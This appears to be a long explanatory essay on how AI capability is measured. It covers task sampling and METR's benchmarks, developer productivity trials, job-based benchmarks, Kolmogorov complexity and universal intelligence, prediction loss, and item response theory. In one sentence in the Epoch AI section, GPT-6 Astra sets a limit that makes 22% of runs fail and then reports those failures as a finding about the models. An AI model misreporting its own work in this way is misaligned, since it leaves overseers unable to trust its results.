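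A skeptic can therefore argue that the task measures specialization. The juveniles support this reading, since they meet few visitors and seldom face the choice. So does a closely related species that roams the reef and can follow clients when they leave. Salwiczek and colleagues tested two of these fish, and neither learned both the task and the reversal. The researchers conclude that adult cleaners are good at noticing which cues matter, rather than at sophisticated reasoning. *Inhibitory control in teleost fish* discusses research on the cleaners' self-control in similar terms, because a cleaner that eats a client's protective mucus instead of its parasites drives the client away.

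The adults' success on the reversal shows that they had more than a fixed habit, because in nature a visiting client never becomes a resident. But specialization is still the better explanation, and it applies equally to tests that apes win. A task that requires reaching for food by hand, for example, suits an animal with hands. Problems drawn from reef life would probably produce a different ranking of the species than problems drawn from forest life, so any ranking should specify the situations it covers.

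### What is an AI system's environment?

Tests of a wrasse should sample the situations it meets on the reef, but tests of a language model could draw on its training data, the human jobs people give it, or the conditions in which it runs.

The training data helps explain a model's strengths, much as life on the reef helps explain the wrasse's. But a test drawn from that data may measure only memory. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin identified 35 of the families of similar tasks in METR's original suite and found that 11 of them consisted of tasks with public solutions. Kwa argues more broadly in his note for METR that developers can train their models on any task a computer can score, so a benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overestimate performance elsewhere unless its tasks are more realistic than the developers' own.

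Human jobs are the obvious source of tasks for conclusions about employment. But sampling from them ties the measurement to humans, because people divided work into jobs to suit workers who do one thing at a time and need sleep. Jobs also change once people have AI. In a 2026 survey of technical workers, METR gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. If they would not have built one without AI, a sample of tasks from before they had AI would not include it.

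An AI system can run day and night, in many copies and with many tools. Speed also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy alone would miss most of that improvement. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, examined contributions to the public code of OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated these times, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a test based on an ordinary working day would leave out such days.

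Which tasks to sample depends on what evaluators want to conclude. They need a sample of jobs to support claims about jobs. For claims about danger, they need to sample the conditions in which a system could do harm, including running as many copies as an attacker can afford, although they can't sample conditions that don't exist yet. Training data is more useful for explaining results and excluding questions a model has already seen than as a source of tasks.

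### How METR's tasks differ from real work

METR's original paper on time horizons, which Witkin quotes, listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones:

| METR's tasks | Real work |
|---|---|
| A computer can score the result | People often have to judge the result |
| The AI works alone | Colleagues and competitors take part |
| Resources are seldom scarce | Money, time or materials may run out |
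| A single mistake is seldom fatal | One mistake may ruin the work |
| Nothing changes unless the AI changes it | Circumstances change in the meantime |

METR also scored the tasks for "messiness", using 16 features of hard real-world work. On the messier half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that this should have been the main result, because those tasks are the most realistic. They are probably closer to real work, but they were built by hand rather than sampled from it. METR's paper also found that models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, so using only the messy half lowers the estimated level of ability more than it changes the trend.

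Familiarity with the work also makes a large difference to how long a task takes. When METR timed people on issues from its own software, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors.

Automatic scoring is the difference most likely to make AI look more capable than it is. A note listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that maintainers would reject many code changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. METR's 2026 study of AI progress inside Anthropic has a similar limitation. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

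### Studies of developer productivity

Another approach is to let people work on their own tasks and measure whether AI helps. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

The first study was close to representative design, because the tasks were real work in familiar code. A second study began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect, because the intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

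They are probably underestimates, because the study no longer controlled which tasks were sampled. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. A participant in the earlier trial describes the same habit in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, so that trial's result may also have had some of this bias.

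Suppose a developer has seven tasks that take 4 hours each without AI and 3.8 hours with it, and three that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 88 hours to 32.6, a saving of 63%. If the developer keeps the three long tasks out of the study, the measured saving would be 5%.

The real bias was probably much smaller. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Their expectations were therefore informative, but the gains on the tasks they submitted were modest. The tasks they didn't submit may be different, and no reanalysis can recover them.

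In one of two attempts to get around the problem, METR surveyed 349 technical workers in 2026 and asked how much more value they create with AI, instead of how much faster they work. They reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, according to the publisher O'Reilly. Asking about value captures tasks that people take on only because they have AI, but METR's earlier work showed that people judge their own gains poorly.

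The other approach is to give everyone the same task. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, so the comparison is cleaner. But the pilot samples only one task, so it can't show how much Fable 5 speeds up research in general.

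### Tests based on jobs

Existing benchmarks cover jobs unevenly. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to an official list of American occupations and their tasks. The benchmarks covered 924 of the 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. By Mercor's count, they reached 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 in healthcare practice. Mercor sells evaluation services and chose which benchmarks to include, but those choices alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

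OpenAI's GDPval (2025) samples more widely. Professionals from 44 occupations contributed tasks based on their work, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses freelance projects that clients had paid for, including architecture, animation and audio. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

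OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in about 71% of comparisons on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, the same model had an automation rate of 2.5%. Neither figure measures the share of human work that AI can do. Both tests use paid work and compare the model's output with a professional's, so much of the difference must come from the kind of work they sample and how they present it. GDPval tasks mostly end in office documents, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require a model to operate design software.

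Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results from July 2026:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best model at the benchmark's release | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The models succeeded as often, or slightly more often, on projects that took professionals longer, so a time horizon would be meaningless here. They failed at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some work that takes a person hours.

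The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to agree with people about earlier models. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human judges. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge has to open the design file to notice the flaw, and current AI models are weak at operating such software. A benchmark that includes only work a computer can score reliably will leave out projects like this one.

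Scores are far higher on more structured professional work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for human employees. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models under test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models it tested, including the two newest, met the employee standard.

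Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. METR likewise builds mostly tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. Choosing tasks this way keeps a benchmark useful for comparing new models, but it leaves out work that AI already does well, so the score understates the share of the job that AI can do. If the benchmark's makers keep replacing tasks this way, scores can show little progress while that share grows.

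### Tasks from animal laboratories

Animal-AI is a simulated 3D arena whose tasks come from experiments on animals. An AI system moves around the arena looking for food, among walls, ramps, transparent barriers and zones to avoid. For a 2019 competition, its designers built 900 tests in ten categories, such as getting around obstacles and remembering where food had gone out of sight. Entrants could train their systems in the arena but not see the tests in advance. A system that had only learned to approach visible food would fail when the food rolled behind a wall.

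In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 of the competition's AI agents. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, and both did poorly at using tools. The children did much better at detours and at finding hidden objects. In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues tested language models that could see the arena and steered by writing commands. The models completed some of the tasks without special training, but the children did better. Those models are two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

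The arena's advantage is that an experimenter can move one wall and leave everything else the same, which is impossible in a freelance project. But finding food in a room is not typical of what language models do, and the models had to steer by written commands, an auxiliary constraint that the children didn't have. The results are therefore good evidence about particular abilities in that arena but weak evidence about performance at work.

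### Abilities that only groups have

These tests mostly score one system at a time, but some abilities appear only when several work together. Groupers are large fish that chase prey in open water, while moray eels can reach prey hiding in the reef. *Fishy Cooperation* (de Waal, 2006) describes how the two hunt together in the Red Sea, with groupers signaling to morays that they want to hunt. A researcher who tested each fish alone in a tank would miss this ability.

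AI systems already benefit from working together. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety has a second agent criticize each piece of work until the agent accepts it or the budget runs out, and reports that this improves the results. In August 2026, METR reported that many AI agents had coordinated during an evaluation.

Running many copies also changes what a low score means. If one attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100). In practice the gain is often smaller, because copies of a model tend to fail at the same tasks, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. The user must also be able to recognize the successful attempt.

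Coordination can add more than repetition because agents can divide the work or share what they learn. They can also pass on mistakes, so a group may do worse than its best member. An evaluator could separate the effects of coordination and repetition by giving the same total computing budget to one agent, many isolated agents, and many agents that can communicate, then repeating the comparison with different group sizes.

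## Difficulty calculated from the task itself

An evaluator can sometimes work out how hard a task is without giving it to anyone. A maze with more junctions is harder to get through, and a number series with a longer rule is harder to continue. Such a scale does not need human completion times or AI results, so it can rank tasks that nobody has solved yet. Some researchers have tried to apply one measure of complexity to every possible task and use it to define intelligence for people, animals and machines.

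### Description length and search time

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since it has no pattern that a shorter program could use.

Letter series from intelligence tests are small enough to work through. Imagine a machine with two markers, both starting on the letter a, and an alphabet that runs in a circle from z back to a. The machine has five instructions: print the current marker's letter, move that marker forward one letter, move it back one letter, switch to the other marker, and return to the start of the program. Each instruction takes 3 bits to store. The machine can print both of these series:

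- a d g j m p s v
- a a z c y e x g

The program for the series that starts a d g prints a letter, moves forward three times and returns to the start. That is five instructions, or 15 bits. The series that starts a a z alternates between two simpler ones, a z y x and a c e g. Its program prints a letter, moves back once, switches markers, prints, moves forward twice, switches back and returns to the start, which makes eight instructions, or 24 bits.

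Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. In the 1970s the mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a version called Kt that charges for time as well:

Kt(x) = the lowest value of [length in bits + log₂(number of steps)] among programs that print x

Each doubling of the running time adds one bit to Kt. Kt behaves more like difficulty because it approximates the logarithm of the time needed to find the program by search. A searcher who knows nothing about the rule can run every program side by side, giving each one half as much time as a program one bit shorter. If a program is *length* bits long and runs for *steps* steps, the search reaches its output after a total of roughly 2^length × steps steps, which equals 2^Kt.

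| | a d g j m p s v | a a z c y e x g |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | 15 bits | 24 bits |
| Steps to print eight letters | 36 | 28 |
| Kt | 20.2 bits | 28.8 bits |
| Approximate search time | 1.2 million steps | 470 million steps |
| Next letter | y | w |

The mixed series takes about 400 times as long to find, although its program runs slightly faster. Running time matters more when a rule is short but slow. If a 40-bit program needs a trillion steps, those steps add another 40 bits to the difficulty, unless a faster program does the same job and is not much longer.

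Another advantage of Kt is that it can be calculated. Kolmogorov complexity can't be calculated in general, because some short programs keep running and there is no reliable way to tell whether they will ever stop and print the data. With Kt, the evaluator can abandon a program once its running time has added too many bits to the total.

Hernández-Orallo, whose 2026 exam measures sequences in bits, built a test on this idea in the late 1990s. His C-test consisted of letter series much like these, and he calculated their difficulty from a variant of Kt. He left out any series that had another continuation about as simple as the intended one. The calculation used no human data, yet people's success fell as the calculated complexity rose, at least within this one family of questions. Their scores also correlated with their results on an ordinary IQ test.

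But programmers can easily prepare a machine for a series test. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of about 960 lines that scored close to the human average on several IQ tests but could do almost nothing else. A good score on such questions is some evidence of wider ability in a person, but not necessarily in a program, because a programmer who knows the types of question can build the patterns in.

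### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that no such narrow program could do well on. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they condensed dozens of definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". At each step, the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, so nobody has to explain the task in words, just as a trainer can teach a dog with treats.

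Their formula adds up the agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score. π (pi) is the agent, a rule that picks an action for every possible history of observations and rewards. ν (nu) is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments. V is the agent's expected reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards usually counting for less. K(ν) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight in the sum.

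One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player should notice and change the guess. Suppose there were only three environments, with fair coins taking 10 bits to describe and each kind of biased coins taking 12. Ignoring the rounds spent learning, two agents would score as follows:

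| Environment | Weight | Always guesses one | Learns the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 4/4096 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coins that land heads 90% of the time | 1/4096 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Coins that land tails 90% of the time | 1/4096 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Total | | 2.36/4096 | 3.62/4096 |

The sum rewards learning, because an agent can't tell at first which environment it is in. It also gives little weight to any one complicated environment. A 30-bit environment counts about a millionth as much as a 10-bit one. Simulating a business would take a very long program, so being hopeless at running a business would hardly lower an agent's score.

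Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with them that intelligence is linked to making good decisions in many environments, but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The objection seems right for a test of practical ability. Occam's razor helps in choosing between explanations of the same data, but an evaluator choosing tasks has no reason to think a task matters less because it takes longer to describe.

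The formula is also impossible to evaluate exactly, since it contains Kolmogorov complexity and an infinite sum. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Their prototype samples random programs, treats each one as an environment, and averages the agent's rewards. Short programs turn up more often in such a sample, so the sampling gives simpler environments more weight without anyone having to calculate their Kolmogorov complexity.

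### The anytime test and a simple learning program

In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed a test that could in principle suit any subject, fast or slow, biological or artificial. The subject acts in a series of small environments, and the next one is more complex if it does well and simpler if it does badly. The researchers called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop at any time and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. They balanced the environments so that random behavior would earn an average reward of zero, and used a version of Kt so that no environment would take too long to respond.

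Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including both of the test's inventors, tried a simplified version in 2011. Each subject moved around a few connected cells. Two objects, Good and Evil, moved among the same cells in a regular pattern, with Good leaving rewards and Evil leaving penalties. The subjects were a small group of people, who played through a graphical interface, and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how well each action works in each situation and usually picks the one with the highest estimate.

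People and Q-learning scored about equally well. The algorithm had no language and no knowledge of the world, and could not have learned to play chess or cook a meal in any reasonable time. Either Q-learning had about as much general intelligence as a person, or the test left out most of what people can do.

Rejecting a test just because people don't come first would be anthropofabulation. But plenty of independent evidence shows that people can learn far more kinds of things than Q-learning can, so this test was a poor measure of generality. The experiment doesn't refute the formula, because it used few environments, short sessions and a simplified design. Some of the people may also have looked for meanings in the display that weren't there, which would be an auxiliary constraint on their performance.

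Even so, part of the trouble probably comes from the theory. Randomly generated simple environments rarely contain anything like a conversation, a tool or an opponent, and a larger sample would not make these more common. Later that year, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others suggested that test environments should include other agents that evolve and become more capable over time. Such environments would be closer to the conditions in which animal intelligence developed, but their difficulty would be much harder to calculate.

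### Which machine measures the complexity?

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. The letter machine has three unused 3-bit codes. Suppose its designer assigns one of them to a new instruction that does everything in the longer program except return to the start. The mixed series then takes two instructions, or 6 bits, while the a d g series still takes 15 bits, so the order of difficulty reverses even though both series are the same as before.

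People differ in a similar way. The series J F M A M J J looks random to anyone who doesn't know the English names of the months. Ranking Singh and Strouse's addition problems by the number of carries would also use a property of the sums themselves, but one that makes them harder for people rather than for GPT-3.5.

A string's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine used to define it, but the values for any two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. This limit hardly matters for a very long string, but for a test question of 15 or 24 bits it can easily be larger than the complexity itself.

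Universal intelligence lacks even this protection, as Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. An evaluator can start from any legitimate weighting of environments and move 99% of the weight to one environment that gives the full reward as long as the agent presses only the left button, and no further reward once it presses any other button. Every environment still has some weight, so the new weighting also satisfies the definition. An agent that always presses left now scores at least 0.99, and one that starts with any other button scores at most 0.01.

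With this kind of construction, an evaluator can bring the score of any agent that a computer can run as close to the maximum as they like. They can also push AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score on a given machine, arbitrarily close to the minimum by using a different machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective, which is especially telling because Hutter helped invent it.

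A defender can fairly reply that nobody would choose such a contrived machine. Leike and Hutter themselves call one of their examples unnatural, because even its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime. Restricting the choice to machines with a few basic instructions would exclude the worst cases. But nobody has found a principled way to identify the natural machine, and the choice among sensible machines may still change which of two short items counts as harder.

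Some of the damage to AIXI can be repaired. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that such an agent can avoid getting stuck on a bad initial guess if it also explores, for example by acting for a while on one randomly chosen hypothesis about its environment. This improves the agent, but the score still depends on the weights.

A more practical reply is to vary the machine, much as Bitterman varied hunger. The evaluator calculates difficulty in several ordinary programming languages and checks whether the items stay in the same order. If they do, the choice of language probably isn't responsible for the result. If they don't, the evaluator can report the results only as relative to a language.

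### Chollet's efficiency measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) chose to define intelligence relative to humans. He reasoned that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must have used a general ability to learn it, since nobody is born knowing chess, but a chess program may contain little except its programmers' understanding of the game.

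He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some details, its score on one task is:

skill reached × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty is the share of a task's solution that the system can't get directly from the solution to its training examples. Priors are the part of the solution the system had from the start, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. The system's intelligence is how efficiently it turns priors and experience into skill, averaged over a chosen scope of tasks. On this measure, AlphaGo could be a better Go player than Lee Sedol and still be less intelligent at Go, because it had played about 2,000 times as many games.

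Chollet argues that a measure of intelligence should cover a human-like range of tasks. No learning method beats any other when averaged over every conceivable task, weighted equally, so a measure has to favor some tasks. Legg and Hutter's weighting does this by favoring simple environments. Chollet also argues that human intelligence is more specialized than it seems. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but a trivial rule does better than they do at finding the longest one. And since people can't put aside the knowledge they are born with, a fair comparison has to give the machine similar knowledge and use only tasks that require nothing beyond it.

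His original ARC puzzles follow this plan. They assume only basic notions that psychologists attribute to young children, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. The ARC-AGI-3 games described earlier also emphasize efficiency, which is measured by counting a player's actions. People still decide which tasks belong in the test, so it has a human anchor, but that anchor is stated openly and other researchers can dispute or replace it.

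The harder problem is calculating the score, because Chollet defines generalization difficulty, priors and experience through Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed exactly. In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) object that his framework gives no usable number for generalization difficulty, and they propose a computable substitute. For each task, the system being tested writes a program in a restricted language of connected blocks. A formula compares this program with a reference solution, and generalization difficulty depends on how far the task is from the nearest tasks in the training set.

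This gives a definite score, called the g-index, without running the programs. But it penalizes correct programs that are built differently from the reference. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues restrict the language partly to make such programs rarer. Calculating the g-index also requires a full list of the training tasks, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models.

Efficiency is reasonable to measure when trying to predict how a system will cope with something new. It matters less for judging a danger that already exists, because a model that learned to break into computers from an enormous amount of data can do just as much harm as one that learned from a few examples.

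### Prediction loss

Another measure for language models, prediction loss, involves no tasks and can be calculated exactly. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its loss on new text measures how well it learned to do this, and a lower loss means better predictions. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", then does the same for the other tokens. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. If three tokens had probabilities of 50%, 10% and 80%, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, for a loss of 1.07.

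Loss is closely related to description length. A program that uses the model's predictions can store a likely token in very few bits and needs more for a surprising one, so a model that predicts a text well can also compress it well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), bases his case for measuring loss on this connection. He describes modern AI as mostly a matter of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large dataset, and he proposes that companies use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

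On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, estimates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is about seven times as fast. A fall of 0.022 raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%.

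The text is code from OpenAI's own software. The models had not trained on the sample, which rules out simple memorization, but it is only one kind of text from one company. If newer models train on more code, they will improve faster on this sample than on other writing. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this objection and suspects that the bend may be an artifact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) calls an artifact unlikely but possible. It notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small and that the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

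Some evidence suggests that the kind of text matters less than one might fear. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov calculated the losses of 19 models that anyone can download on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed whichever text he used. But the 19 didn't include OpenAI's models, so only OpenAI can check whether the bend appears with other text.

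#### What loss leaves out

A model goes through more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, in which it practices on problems and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, points out that loss does not depend on this stage. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

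| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines results from many benchmarks and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The score rose from GPT-4o to o3 by more than the 20 points between those two reference models, while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scored below o1 and o3.

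The sevenfold acceleration is evidence that pretraining started improving much faster in 2026, not that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. OpenAI's losses barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while METR's time horizons doubled many times, so loss can't be a measure of overall capability.

Loss is still informative. In Ivanov's data, a simple formula using a model's loss and release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the capability index. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as it rose for the best downloadable models. Better pretraining was therefore associated with roughly half of those models' progress, though Ivanov is unsure whether the proportion is similar at the leading companies. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Faisal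 reports that Kaplan thinks loss tends to indicate a minimum level of capability but no maximum.

A model can also have a very high loss without being less capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to the first Z in the text, so its loss would be infinite even if it excelled at everything else. Nobody would build such a model for ordinary use, but if regulators limited how low a model's loss could go, a company would have a reason to look for subtler ways to raise its model's loss.

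### Units, and tasks that matter

A 24-bit letter series and a 24-bit maze are equally difficult only relative to a language that can describe both, so bits are not a universal unit of difficulty. Prediction losses are also hard to compare, because each company splits text into tokens differently and uses its own sample of text. Loss per token will usually be lower when the tokens are shorter. Faisal reports that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves are comparable, not their heights.

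Evaluators can fix part of this. Ivanov adjusted his losses so that they didn't depend on how a model divides text, and companies could agree on a shared sample that none of them trains on. Somebody would still have to choose the sample, and the choice matters because a model's loss on legal contracts may not fall at the same rate as its loss on virology papers. An evaluator worried about biological weapons might learn little from the contracts.

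Both kinds of measure are only weakly connected to practical abilities. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Description length is even harder to apply to practical work. An evaluator can count the bits in a letter series because the machine and the rule are both known, but nobody can write the shortest program for breaking into a hospital's network, let alone prove that it is the shortest.

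Exact complexity matters less for tasks that evaluators generate themselves. Someone who creates a series from a 40-bit rule knows that its complexity is at most 40 bits. A simpler rule might still give the same series, which would make the item easier than its label indicates. The evaluator can search for shorter rules, especially for 40-bit items on which a model does suspiciously well.

The strongest argument for these scales is that they extend beyond what any system can do today. Suppose a model solves nearly all 20-bit series, half of the 30-bit ones, and almost none of the 40-bit ones. An evaluator can make 50-bit series now, predict when a model will solve them, and use new ones each time so that memorized answers don't help. This works for abilities that generated items can isolate, such as finding a rule or keeping track of several things at once. To forecast a break-in at a hospital,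 the evaluator would also have to know how much of each ability the attack requires, which can't be calculated from the bits in a letter series.

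## Difficulty estimated from the results of AI systems

Evaluators can estimate a task's difficulty from the results of AI systems even when nobody can calculate it, as with breaking into a hospital's network. They can build simulated networks, let many AI systems attack them, and record which systems get into which networks. They can then use item response theory to estimate the difficulty of every task and the ability of every system from these results. This method doesn't require human completion times or a theory of what makes a task hard.

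### From a table of results to a scale

A common version is the two-parameter model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

This is the formula for a system's characteristic curve, except that a now describes the item. The item's difficulty, d, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes that point. The model's ability, θ, is the same for every item.

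Suppose three models attempt four tasks, hundreds of times each:

| Task | People who succeed | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a Basque recipe into Korean | 1% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Book a train ticket on an unfamiliar website | 90% | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Count the people in a crowded photograph | 75% | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Build a chair in 3D design software | 5% | 5% | 12% | 27% |

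To find the abilities and difficulties by hand, we convert each success rate p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. According to the formula, the log-odds equal a(θ − d), so each item's log-odds should form a straight line when plotted against ability.

The abilities are still unknown, but B's log-odds are halfway between A's and C's on every task, so B's ability must be halfway between theirs. The results don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so we can set A's ability to 0 and C's to 2, which makes B's 1. A task's discrimination is then the rise in log-odds per unit of ability, and its difficulty is the ability at which the log-odds reach zero.

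| Task | Log-odds for A, B, C | Discrimination | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Train ticket | −3, 0, 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Photograph | −1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chair | −3, −2, −1 | 1 | 3 |

The recipe is the hardest task for people and the easiest for all three models. The calculation did not use the human success rates. The ticket and the photograph are equally difficult, but the ticket separates weak models from strong ones much better.

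Suppose a fourth model, D, attempts only the photograph and the chair, succeeding 88% of the time on the photograph and 50% on the chair. Its average is 69%, compared with C's 73% on all four tasks. But both of D's results correspond to an ability of 3, so D is the stronger model. Its average is lower because it took a harder test.

In practice, evaluators often have only one result per item from each system, so the observed success rate is either 0% or 100%, and the log-odds of both are infinite. Software therefore searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that together make the whole table of results most probable. It can start from average scores, fit a curve to each item, use the curves to improve the ability estimates, and repeat until the estimates stop changing much.

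The software can estimate model ability and item difficulty together, even though each is defined in terms of the other, because there are usually far more results than unknowns. A hundred models and 500 items give 50,000 results, from which the software has to estimate 100 abilities, 500 difficulties and 500 discriminations. If no single scale fits the results, the poor fit will be visible.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

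The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which treats each whole benchmark as one item. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks. Their scores come from Epoch's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch AI includes its own tests and the leaderboards partly because developers may report only flattering results.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the two-parameter formula, with a benchmark score between 0 and 1 in place of the chance of success. A model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to be included, because scores near 0 or 1 give little information about ability. WeirdML, which tests unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, the original set of ARC puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, so comparing them shows the effect of the slope, Epoch's name for discrimination.

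| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
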